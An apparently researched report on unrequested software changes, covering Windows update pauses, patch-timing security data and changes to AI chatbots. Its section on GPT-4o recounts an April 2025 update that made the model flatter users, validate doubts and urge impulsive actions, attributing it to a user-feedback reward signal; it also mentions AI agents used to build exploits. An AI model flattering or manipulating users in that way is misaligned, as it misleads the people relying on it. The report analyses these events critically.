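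Ten days later Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) announced the details to volunteer testers. Users could renew the 35-day pause as often as they liked. The power menu would always offer plain "Restart" and "Shut down" commands beside the ones that install updates. Microsoft also added the device type to the names of driver updates. Previously several drivers could have identical names, so a user who wanted to avoid a new display driver might not have been able to tell it from a battery driver.

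Aria Hanson, who wrote the announcement, had read 7,621 user comments over several months. People repeatedly complained that updates came at bad times and that they had too little control over when updates happened. The comments are good evidence of what annoyed the people who wrote them, but those people are fewer than one in 100,000 of Windows' more than a billion users. Microsoft's announcements include no estimate of how many people had blocked updates, or how many would do so once it was easy.

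The Driver Quality Initiative, which Microsoft divides into four parts, followed in May 2026. The first part moves other companies' drivers out of the kernel where possible, or replaces them with general-purpose drivers that Microsoft writes. The second tightens the checks on companies that supply drivers. The third removes outdated and low-quality drivers from Windows Update. The fourth measures performance, heat and power use as well as crashes, because a driver can halve a laptop's battery life without ever crashing it.

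*WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11* (2026), by Microsoft's programme leads, reports that Microsoft now rejects drivers containing known problem files when companies submit them for signing, the step that marks a driver as approved for Windows. Microsoft was also preparing a system that would use Windows Update to return affected PCs to an earlier, working driver. That system could have let Microsoft reverse the bad Intel sound driver without waiting for users to find the cause. But the rollback would be another change that the user had not requested, and someone who had chosen the newer driver for a particular game could lose it.

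### What had reached ordinary users by late 2026

The changes to updates arrived unevenly. At the end of July, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) reported that many of the improvements were still with testers and would start to reach other PCs in the autumn.

| Change | Status for ordinary Windows 11 users |
|---|---|
| Pause that users can renew without limit | Gradual release from 14 July 2026 |
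| Shutting down without installing updates | Working on a PC with the optional August 2026 update |
| One restart a month | On Microsoft's help pages by July 2026, with exceptions |
| Remote return to an earlier driver | Planned for September 2026 |
| Security products that rely less on the kernel | First products due by the end of 2026, others in 2027 |

The update that included the renewable pause also made changes that gave people reasons to use it. Microsoft's *July 14, 2026—KB5101650 (OS Builds 26200.8875 and 26100.8875)* (2026) warns that a security change might stop some programs that use unregistered networking components. The update also ended new sign-ups for picture passwords, which let people sign in by drawing on a photograph. Microsoft didn't add the picture password change to the page until 5 August, three weeks after the release, so users who read the notes on the first day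 would not have learned about it from them.

Microsoft handled one fault in the July 2026 update better than it did the file deletions of 2018. It withheld the update from a limited number of Dell PCs because a clash with an Intel driver could cause sudden shutdowns, overheating and battery drain, according to Microsoft's *The July 2026 Windows security update is now available* (2026). Dell had reported the problem, and Microsoft later issued a special update to fix it. Withholding an update only from the machines at risk lets everyone else receive the security fixes, which worried users miss if they pause all updates.

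The separate power commands took longer to arrive. In September a writer for Windows Latest (2026) clicked "Shut down" after downloading the optional August update, and the PC turned off without installing it. Optional updates usually preview the next month's regular update, so other users probably received the change soon afterwards.

The single monthly restart has exceptions. According to Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026), Windows still installs emergency fixes, critical drivers, new antivirus data and updates to AI components as soon as they are available. Microsoft justifies the exceptions as protection. This reason clearly applies to antivirus data, but less clearly to AI components, which included image search in the July package.

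People who stayed on Windows 10 did not benefit from the reversal. Windows Latest's *Windows 10 PCs can’t pause updates unless enrolled in the ESU program* (December 2025) found that the pause button no longer worked on PCs outside Microsoft's extended support programme. It was unclear whether this was deliberate or a fault. These PCs no longer received monthly security fixes, so they had fewer updates to pause.

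On Windows 11, automatic installation remained the default. Microsoft released the yearly feature update, version 26H2, on 29 September 2026 and was offering it to all eligible PCs by 19 November (Giret, 2026, *Windows 11 Version 26H2 Availability Expands to All Eligible PCs*). PCs on the two previous versions could now receive it without their owners checking for updates (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft expands automatic Windows 11 26H2 delivery through Windows Update*). Support for the older of those versions, 24H2, had ended for Home and Pro users on 13 October. TechRadar noted in April that even the renewable pause would not prevent a forced update once support ended for a PC's version of Windows.

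## Measurements of the security risk from blocked and delayed updates

Windows 11 users can now put off updates indefinitely by renewing a pause. The protection they lose depends on how soon attackers exploit the flaws that the updates fix, and the trouble they avoid depends on how often updates do harm. No study seems to have followed people who blocked updates out of distrust and counted how many fell victim to attacks. Any estimate therefore has to combine figures on how quickly people update and how quickly attackers move with the histories of particular flaws.

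### What automatic installation gained

The best evidence on what automatic updates achieved comes from *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006), which analysed billions of queries to Microsoft's servers from about 300 million computers. Fewer than 5% of Windows XP computers had the latest fixes when they downloaded Service Pack 2, the release that made automatic installation the default. In January 2006, more than 90% of the computers that contacted the update service were fully up to date. Two days after a new security update came out, fewer than 20% still needed it.

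The two percentages describe different groups. The 5% comes from one download server's records, while the 90% covers only computers that contacted the update service, so it leaves out PCs whose owners had turned updates off. Wash and colleagues describe the 5% as users of Service Pack 1, but 60% of the computers still ran the original release of XP. Faster internet connections may also explain part of the improvement, but a change this large in under two years would be hard to explain without the new default.

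Automatic updates have not kept every Windows computer up to date. Wash and colleagues cite Microsoft figures showing that in 2011, 66% of Windows users were fully up to date and 84% had at least one of the three latest updates. *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) cites Microsoft's estimate that close to a quarter of Windows PCs were not always up to date in 2015.

Distrust probably accounts for only part of this lag. The 2018 study asked 200 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk how often various complaints about updates were true. About 40% believed that updates caused inconveniences such as long installations and needless restarts, and 29% doubted that updates were necessary. Only 7.5% believed that updates carried a risk of malicious software or lost data. The 7.5% figure understates distrust because the researchers did not include complaints about new bugs or removed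 features in any of the three categories.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

A security update can help attackers as well as users, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the update to work out what flaw the vendor fixed. AI makes this easier. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI tool built for this purpose. Some attackers may not need the update at all. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public update was available.

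Estimates of how long users have before an attack range from months to negative values (the attack came before the date researchers count from), largely because researchers count from different events. The security company VulnCheck recorded 495 flaws as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median time from a flaw's public listing to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attackers exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of listing.

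Garrity also found that attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of their listing, about the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Since 495 flaws were exploited in total, this suggests that attackers first use around 40% of exploited flaws within a month and 60% later. Someone who always installed repairs a month late would therefore have fixed more than half of these flaws before attacks began. The estimate is rough, since a repair may appear before or after the listing, and attacks can go unnoticed for a while. It also fits website owners better than home users, because a third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites.

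*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from the security firm Mandiant, estimates a mean time to attack of minus seven days for intrusions in 2025, which means that attackers struck, on average, a week before a patch existed. A few flaws that attackers had secretly used for months could lower this mean considerably, so both it and VulnCheck's median of 80 days can be correct.

Updating cannot protect a computer from attacks on a flaw before a patch exists, but installing the patch promptly still helps because attacks tend to have few targets while the flaw is secret. Wash and colleagues cite research that found attacks on such flaws increased between twofold and 100,000-fold once the flaws became public.

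Attacks come fastest after someone publishes working attack code. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers used 91% of flaws with public code within 48 hours, and in one case within 35 minutes. These times are measured from the code's publication, which may come long after the repair.

AI agents can also write the code themselves. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, reports that the first break-in took less than four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June, so they can't show whether such campaigns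 have since shortened the median.

Organisations install repairs much more slowly than this. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. In 2025 they fully repaired 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, put the median for such flaws at 87 days. A US government directive recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within three days.

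The explanation CyberScoop quotes for these delays is that organisations often face more flaws than they have time to fix. A bad experience with updates may also lengthen the delay, as it did for some of the administrators Li and colleagues interviewed. Verizon's figures don't distinguish delays caused by caution from those caused by a shortage of staff, so they don't measure distrust.

### WannaCry and the 35-day pause

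On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry began using the flaw to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It locked files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide, and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments.

Home users had no 35-day pause in 2017. If they had, a pause that began on 14 March would have ended on 18 April, 24 days before the attack. Two in a row would have lasted until 23 May, 11 days after it. Until July 2026, Home users had to install the waiting updates between pauses, so they would have had the fix in time. Today's rule lets them renew a pause without installing those updates, so someone who did this would still have lacked the fix when the attack came.

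Even a single pause would have carried some risk. On 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack code for the flaw, and other attackers were using it before WannaCry appeared. A user whose pause ended on 18 April would have been exposed for four days to code anyone could download. The danger was greater in large offices, where one infected machine could reach many others, than in homes, where routers usually block the kind of connection WannaCry used. A person who blocked updates on an office PC therefore also put colleagues at risk.

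An organisation that took Verizon's median of 43 days to install the patch would have escaped the WannaCry attack, but one that took Moody's median of 87 days would not have.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released patches for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Website administrators had a few days to install the patches, compared with almost two months for WannaCry's victims.

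Word of the flaws had leaked, and attacks began before the repair was released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first request resembling an attack reached the company's decoy servers, which exist only to detect attacks, about 16 hours before the repair.

Early attempts don't appear to have worked. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a break-in as of 23 October. By 26 October, five days after the repair, attacks had succeeded against decoys a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread harm.

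*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that two days later there were real victims, with 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. By the same day, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts, but only two successes against its vulnerable decoys, both from one address (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

An administrator who installed the patch on the first or second day was therefore probably in time, but one who waited a week was relying on luck. The small number of known break-ins doesn't prove that waiting was safe. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, which would have left attackers fewer vulnerable servers. Break-ins can also go unnoticed for months.

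The flaws affected every version of PHP since 5.4, and administrators who had avoided updates for years had a harder time fixing them. OffSeq lists finished fixes only for the 8.2 to 8.5 series. For some older versions, administrators could get the fix only as source code, which they had to compile or have someone else compile. Arghire notes that many servers ran outdated versions.

The case is weak evidence about home PCs, which rarely run PHP. It matters most for administrators who test updates for a month before installing them on important machines, because attackers needed only about a week.

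### When it pays to wait

The case for waiting is that some repairs are faulty, and that other people will find the faults if given time. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a rule. An administrator should install a repair as soon as

p_fail(t) × R + A ≤ p_breach(t) × B

where t is the time since the repair came out. On the left, p_fail(t) is the chance that the repair is faulty even though nobody has yet reported a problem, R is the cost of recovering from a faulty repair, and A is the cost of installing it. On the right, p_breach(t) is the chance that leaving the flaw open will lead to a break-in, and B is the cost of recovering from one. The chance of an undiscovered fault falls as more people install the repair. The chance of a break-in rises, at least at first, as more attackers learn how to use the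 flaw.

If installation costs almost nothing, the rule becomes p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t), where C is the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of a faulty repair. C is usually above 1, because recovering from a break-in requires finding out what the attacker did as well as reinstalling the system. It can be below 1 if a faulty repair corrupts files unnoticed for a year.

To estimate p_fail, the probability that a patch is faulty, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 publicly listed flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce the fault, and the longest delay was 500 days. Three of the revised patches were also faulty.

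Suppose a break-in costs five times as much as a faulty patch (C = 5). On the day of release, a patch has an 18% chance of being faulty, so installing it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 3.6%. After 17.5 days, vendors have identified 10 of the 20 faulty patches. The other 10 are among the 102 patches that still look sound, so the chance of a fault is now about 10%, and installing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above about 2%.

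Beattie and colleagues had no good figures for the chance of a break-in, which varies from site to site. They suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before installing a patch, because the discovery of new faults in patches slowed noticeably at those points. They also admitted that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since nobody would install patches early and find the faults.

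Their count probably overstates the danger from patches, because they treated every revised patch as faulty from the day it came out. They counted one Microsoft patch as faulty for six months, although it did no harm for the first four, until a later service pack conflicted with it. The figures are also 25 years old, so they can't show how reliable patches are today.

The rule has held up better than the numbers. In the PHP case, attackers were trying to break in before the patch existed, so p_breach was already substantial on the first day and an administrator had little reason to wait ten days. For a home PC behind a router, a week's delay could still satisfy the rule if there is no sign that attackers are using any of the flaws fixed by that month's update.

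People may overestimate p_fail. Shostack, who worked on the study, wrote on a mailing list that "bad patches stand out in an admin's memory, while ok patches cognitively disappear". If so, even someone who applied the rule carefully would tend to wait too long to patch.

### Updates that carry an attack

Attackers can tamper with an update, and the people who install it first are then the first victims. In June 2017 attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to deliver NotPetya, which made computers unusable. NotPetya then spread to other machines on the same networks, partly through the flaw that WannaCry had used, which companies could have fixed by installing another update.

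In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The updates began to go out in March and the public learned of the backdoor in December, so delaying installation by a few weeks would not have helped.

In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of several very popular JavaScript packages, including "chalk" and "debug", into handing over login details, then published versions designed to steal cryptocurrency. Other programmers noticed within hours, and the bad versions came down the same day. Only people who downloaded them before they were removed were at risk, so a short delay in installing updates would have protected users.

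That month pnpm, a package manager that programmers use to download such components, added a setting that ignores versions younger than a chosen age. Yarn and Bun, two similar tools, soon added their own. Waiting one day would have avoided the September attack. It would also delay an urgent fix by a day, so pnpm lets users exempt particular packages.

A waiting period can work without other users becoming victims first, because security companies scan new packages automatically. This partly answers the objection that Beattie and colleagues raised to their own advice. But the protection depends on how well the scans work, and an attack as well hidden as the one on SolarWinds would go undetected for longer than most programmers would be willing to wait.

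### The outages of November 2026

Rushed fixes can also cause failures without any attacker. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that organisations were racing to fix flaws that AI had found, and that the director of national intelligence blamed this rush for the NSA's outage.

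Officials have attributed only one of these outages, the NSA's, to hurried patching. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The NSA outage supports testing a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, even when there is no time for a month of testing. It doesn't show how often fast patching goes wrong, because agencies that patch quickly without trouble don't make the news.

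### What else a workaround can expose

Workarounds that block updates can create risks beyond the missed fixes, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. The main concern is that people trying to block updates may download malware. Windows Update uses certificates to confirm that a PC has reached a genuine Microsoft server, but someone who finds a blocking tool through a forum has no similar assurance about its source.

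Downloading software can be dangerous even from an official website. The National Academies' *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017) recounts a case that Kevin Fu, a specialist in medical device security, described at a workshop. A ventilator manufacturer told customers to download an update from its website, where attackers had planted malicious software. Fu was the first to report it, although many customers had presumably visited the page already. The same thing could happen to anyone who has to download software by hand, including a tool that blocks updates.

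A workaround can also disable protections that the user meant to keep. Microsoft's built-in antivirus program normally gets its descriptions of new threats through Windows Update. Pausing updates doesn't stop these descriptions from arriving, but disabling the update service can. A user who disables the service to avoid a redesign may end up with an antivirus program that appears to be running but gradually becomes less useful.

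Antivirus updates can themselves cause harm. Fu recalled a Rhode Island hospital where antivirus software wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as a threat. The admissions system stopped working, and the hospital turned away all new patients except those with gunshot wounds. For most home users, though, losing protection against new threats is probably the greater risk.

### A short delay and an indefinite block

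The table compares how different delays would have worked in four of these cases. It assumes that the person used the affected software and, for the malicious packages, would have downloaded them on the day of the attack.

| Delay before installing | WannaCry, 2017 | PHP flaws, 2026 | JavaScript packages, 2025 | SolarWinds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repaired in time | Probably repaired in time | At risk | At risk |
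| One day | Repaired in time | Probably repaired in time | Avoided | At risk |
| 35 days | Repaired in time | At risk | Avoided | At risk |
| 70 days | At risk | At risk | Avoided | At risk |
| Indefinite | At risk | At risk | Avoided | Avoided |

A one-day delay does best in these cases, although four famous cases can't show which kind of attack is more common. An indefinite block does better than the one-day delay only in the SolarWinds case, and it also keeps out the fixes for the Windows flaw, the PHP flaws and any flaws discovered later.

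Blocking updates becomes riskier as missing fixes accumulate. VulnCheck recorded about 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones in the first half of 2026. If each unpatched flaw independently had a 1.4% chance of being exploited, a PC missing ten fixes would have about a 13% chance of containing at least one flaw that attackers were using, and a PC missing 100 would have about a 76% chance. These figures cover attacks anywhere, not the chance that attackers will reach a particular PC, and the true rate for Windows may be quite different. But they show why a person can skip one month's updates without consequences and wrongly conclude that skipping updates is safe.

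Blocking updates for a long time can also make it harder to resume them. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), some of the certificates that let PCs connect to Windows Update will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. PCs with recent monthly updates already have the replacements. To get them, PCs on supported versions of Windows 10 generally need the July 2026 security update or a later one, while PCs on Windows 11 version 24H2 need only the September 2025 update. Windows 11 versions 25H2 and later need no additional update.

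A PC that misses its deadline will stop receiving all updates from Windows Update, even if its owner has turned them back on. On a supported version, the owner can still download the necessary package from Microsoft's online catalogue and install it manually. On an unsupported version, the owner has to upgrade Windows first.

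## Case reports of AI products changed without users asking

A user who blocks a Windows update keeps the old version. AI functions in Windows and browsers also arrive with updates to software on the user's own machine, so the user can ignore them and often turn them off. Users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can't block a new version, because the language model behind it runs on the company's servers. When OpenAI replaces the model, people get the new one the next time they type a message, and they can return to the old one only if OpenAI offers it.

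### The update that flattered users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. Over the next year, the company released five major updates to the model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* sometimes gave users very little information. In August 2024, the company wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the model's answers had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes in detail was still an area of research. Microsoft, by comparison, can list the bugs that a Windows update fixes.

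On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. The release note mentioned better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

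The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, and each had looked beneficial by itself. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

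OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company relied on the test and trial results over the testers' concerns. Microsoft made a similar mistake when it relied on vote counts before the October 2018 update that deleted files. OpenAI's trial also shows that people can like an unrequested change that is bad for them, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a vendor should have made it.

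OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users had no option to refuse or undo the update, although they could write instructions asking for a different style. The company admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small changes in future and to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a release.

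OpenAI's central control of ChatGPT helped with the repair, because users didn't have to install anything to get the old version back. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put their number at 500 million a week. The evidence of how they reacted is little more than complaints, because OpenAI didn't report in either of its two accounts how many people objected or stopped using the product.

Some changes are harder for users to notice. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 model spent on some answers. By mistake, it also shortened the time for the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. The setting kept the same label but gave users less thinking than before for 25 days, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

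### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period. An old conversation with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites software research recommending that companies warn developers before removing a function and tell them what to use instead. OpenAI skipped this step for ChatGPT's users.

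OpenAI reversed course within a day. In a statement that Willison reproduced, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 8 August that Plus subscribers could choose GPT-4o again and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to keep old models. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that paying users then got a setting that displayed the older models, and that Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

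Many of the protests appeared on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the change. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it, for example as a companion or friend. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

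Lai tested something close to reactance theory by searching the posts for language about lost choice and for demands framed as rights. Of the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made such demands, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Posts that mentioned lost choice in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to make these demands. Emotional language showed no such pattern.

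This fits reactance but is weak evidence for it. The 52% represents 16 posts, and saying that a company "forced" a change is already close to complaining about rights. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so a few hundred people could have produced what looked like a mass protest.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI to compare opinions of each company's models before and after a release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. Complaints about the forced upgrade and the removal of features increased, but so did complaints that the new model performed worse. Users became less angry after GPT-5.1 came out, but they did not become enthusiastic.

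The removal of choice can't explain all of the anger. Altman said the part of GPT-5 that selects a model for each question had broken on the first day, which made the product seem much less capable. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had an even worse reception on Reddit, with negative posts up by 16 points, although nobody had to switch to it. Many people couldn't get it to work because demand was so high. Users don't dislike every new model, though. Anthropic's Claude 4 improved opinion of the company.

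Users who kept GPT-4o also kept the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to reduce. Wu notes that the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. The switch was meant to protect people in distress, and OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But users who had pushed to keep GPT-4o might get a different model just when they most wanted GPT-4o.

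### The retirement that OpenAI did not reverse

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February. This time users had about two weeks' notice, and the company gave longer notice when it retired two other models later in the year.

| Model removed from ChatGPT | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
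| GPT-4o, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now had a better personality and let users adjust the tone.

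The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because after August only paying users could select it, and only through a setting. If the percentage covers everyone who used ChatGPT, most of the people counted had no access to the old model. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Still, most people seem to have accepted the default, as most Windows users do.

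The second removal caused more protest than the first, but OpenAI went ahead with it. Wu collected 61,846 original #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and posting peaked around the February retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a related model, to classify the posts. Of the posts with a clear meaning, 2.3% were mainly about switching to an alternative or finding another way to use GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% argued that nothing else could replace it.

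The posts can't show how many people left, because someone who cancels a subscription and moves to another company's chatbot may have no reason to keep posting under a hashtag about the old one. Lai suggests that many users saw GPT-4o as inseparable from OpenAI, so moving to a competitor would not have brought back the companion they had lost.

As with Windows updates, business customers had more leeway. They could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks) until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

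### Copilot buttons in Windows

Microsoft began adding its Copilot assistant to Windows 11 through ordinary updates in 2023, and later added AI functions to many of the built-in programs the same way. In March 2026 Microsoft promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Photos, Widgets, the text editor Notepad and the screenshot program Snipping Tool. By the end of July, it was simplifying AI in its built-in programs and planned to bring many of its improvements to ordinary users from the autumn.

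This is only a partial withdrawal. Microsoft can remove an entry point, which is a button or menu item that opens Copilot, without removing the assistant. The company promised "transparency, choice and control" over AI, but it didn't announce a setting that turns all of it off at once.

Microsoft attributed its plans for Windows to feedback from users. Its two announcements contain no figures on how many people used the Copilot buttons, hid them or removed the assistant, so the public evidence is mostly complaints from vocal users. A company has little reason to keep a button that few people click, so low usage might have influenced the decision as much as anger did.

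### The off switch in Firefox

When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of Mozilla in December 2025, the company announced plans to turn its Firefox browser into an AI browser. Dataconomy reports that an open letter criticising the plans got more than 5,000 upvotes on Reddit. Enzor-DeMeo, who had already said that the AI features would be optional, then promised a "kill switch" to turn them all off. According to Windows Central, neither Microsoft's Edge nor Google's Chrome had a clear one-click equivalent at the time. Mozilla has since published usage figures for the switch.

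Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, added the switch. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) explains that it blocks the browser's present and future generative AI features and stops pop-ups that advertise them. Users can also block individual features, such as translation, link previews or the sidebar chatbot. Their choices stay in place when Firefox updates itself. Users can therefore get security fixes without the AI features, whereas iTunes users who wanted to keep their sidebar had to give up later fixes.

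Six months later, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "almost nobody used" the button to turn off AI. About 1% of users had turned AI off completely, and 3% had turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI, while most people found translation useful. The previous November, the technologist Anil Dash (2025) had urged Mozilla to add such a button and guessed that only a "tiny percentage" of people wanted it.

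The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* concludes that most people who had asked for the switch either never used it or found some AI features worth keeping, but the figures don't establish this. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so 1% is about two million people, 400 times the number who upvoted the letter. Everyone who upvoted it could have turned AI off without noticeably changing the percentage.

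The figures also don't show that the other 96% wanted the AI features. According to Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, "Available" means that users can see and use a feature, while "Enabled" means that they have opted in. Someone who never opens the chatbot has little reason to block it. The count also excludes anyone who objected strongly enough to change browsers.

Enzor-DeMeo argues that the option matters even if few people use it. Forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues lend this some support, since slight control made people more willing to use an algorithm. But Mozilla would need to compare users' trust before and after it added the switch, or between people with and without it, to know whether the switch had the same effect.

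### Version pinning and missed repairs

Developers can sometimes avoid unrequested changes to a model through version pinning, which means setting a program to keep using one known version. Their software sends requests directly to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API). A request can name a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, or a moving label, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, which always pointed to a recent ChatGPT version. Only the dated name protects developers from these changes.

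An agent also depends on its harness, the software around its model. Developers can pin the harness too, by installing a numbered version and turning off automatic updates. If they pin only the model or only the harness, the other can still change. For example, even with the same model, a harness update can change how often the agent asks permission, as happened when Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent.

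Developers have good reason to pin a model version, because a new model that is better on average can still be worse at a task they need. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an old model completes 900 of 1,000 tasks. A new one completes 930, including 70 that the old one failed, but fails at 40 that the old one could do. A developer whose product depends on those 40 tasks will want to stay with the old model until they have rewritten their instructions for the new one.

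A pinned model also keeps its faults. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to better recognise signs of distress and point people to crisis services. Developers who stay on an earlier version miss such improvements unless they add their own safeguards. An unchanging model also helps attackers, since a prompt that works against it today will probably still work next month. Pinning the harness can be even riskier, because an unrepaired flaw there could give an attacker access to files and passwords.

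Administrators who test Windows updates on a few machines face the same trade-off, and developers can use a similar method. They can run the same set of typical tasks on each new version and move the pin if the results are acceptable. This turns an unrequested change into an approved one, but somebody has to do the testing each time, and a pin that nobody revisits becomes more like a disabled update service.

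Pinning also works only for versions that the company offers. In March 2025 OpenAI released an improved GPT-4o under the moving label and said that a dated version would follow within weeks. OpenAI removed the moving label from the API in February 2026, and Wu found that the dated version had not appeared by that August. Developers could therefore keep the November 2024 version but not the later one, even if they preferred it.

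Ordinary ChatGPT users have no equivalent of a dated version. Organisations can turn on older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Individual subscribers can sometimes select an older model, but they then lose the newer one's improvements. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant and at the same time removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code. Paying users could keep canvas for a while by choosing an older model.

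### How far the Windows pattern recurs

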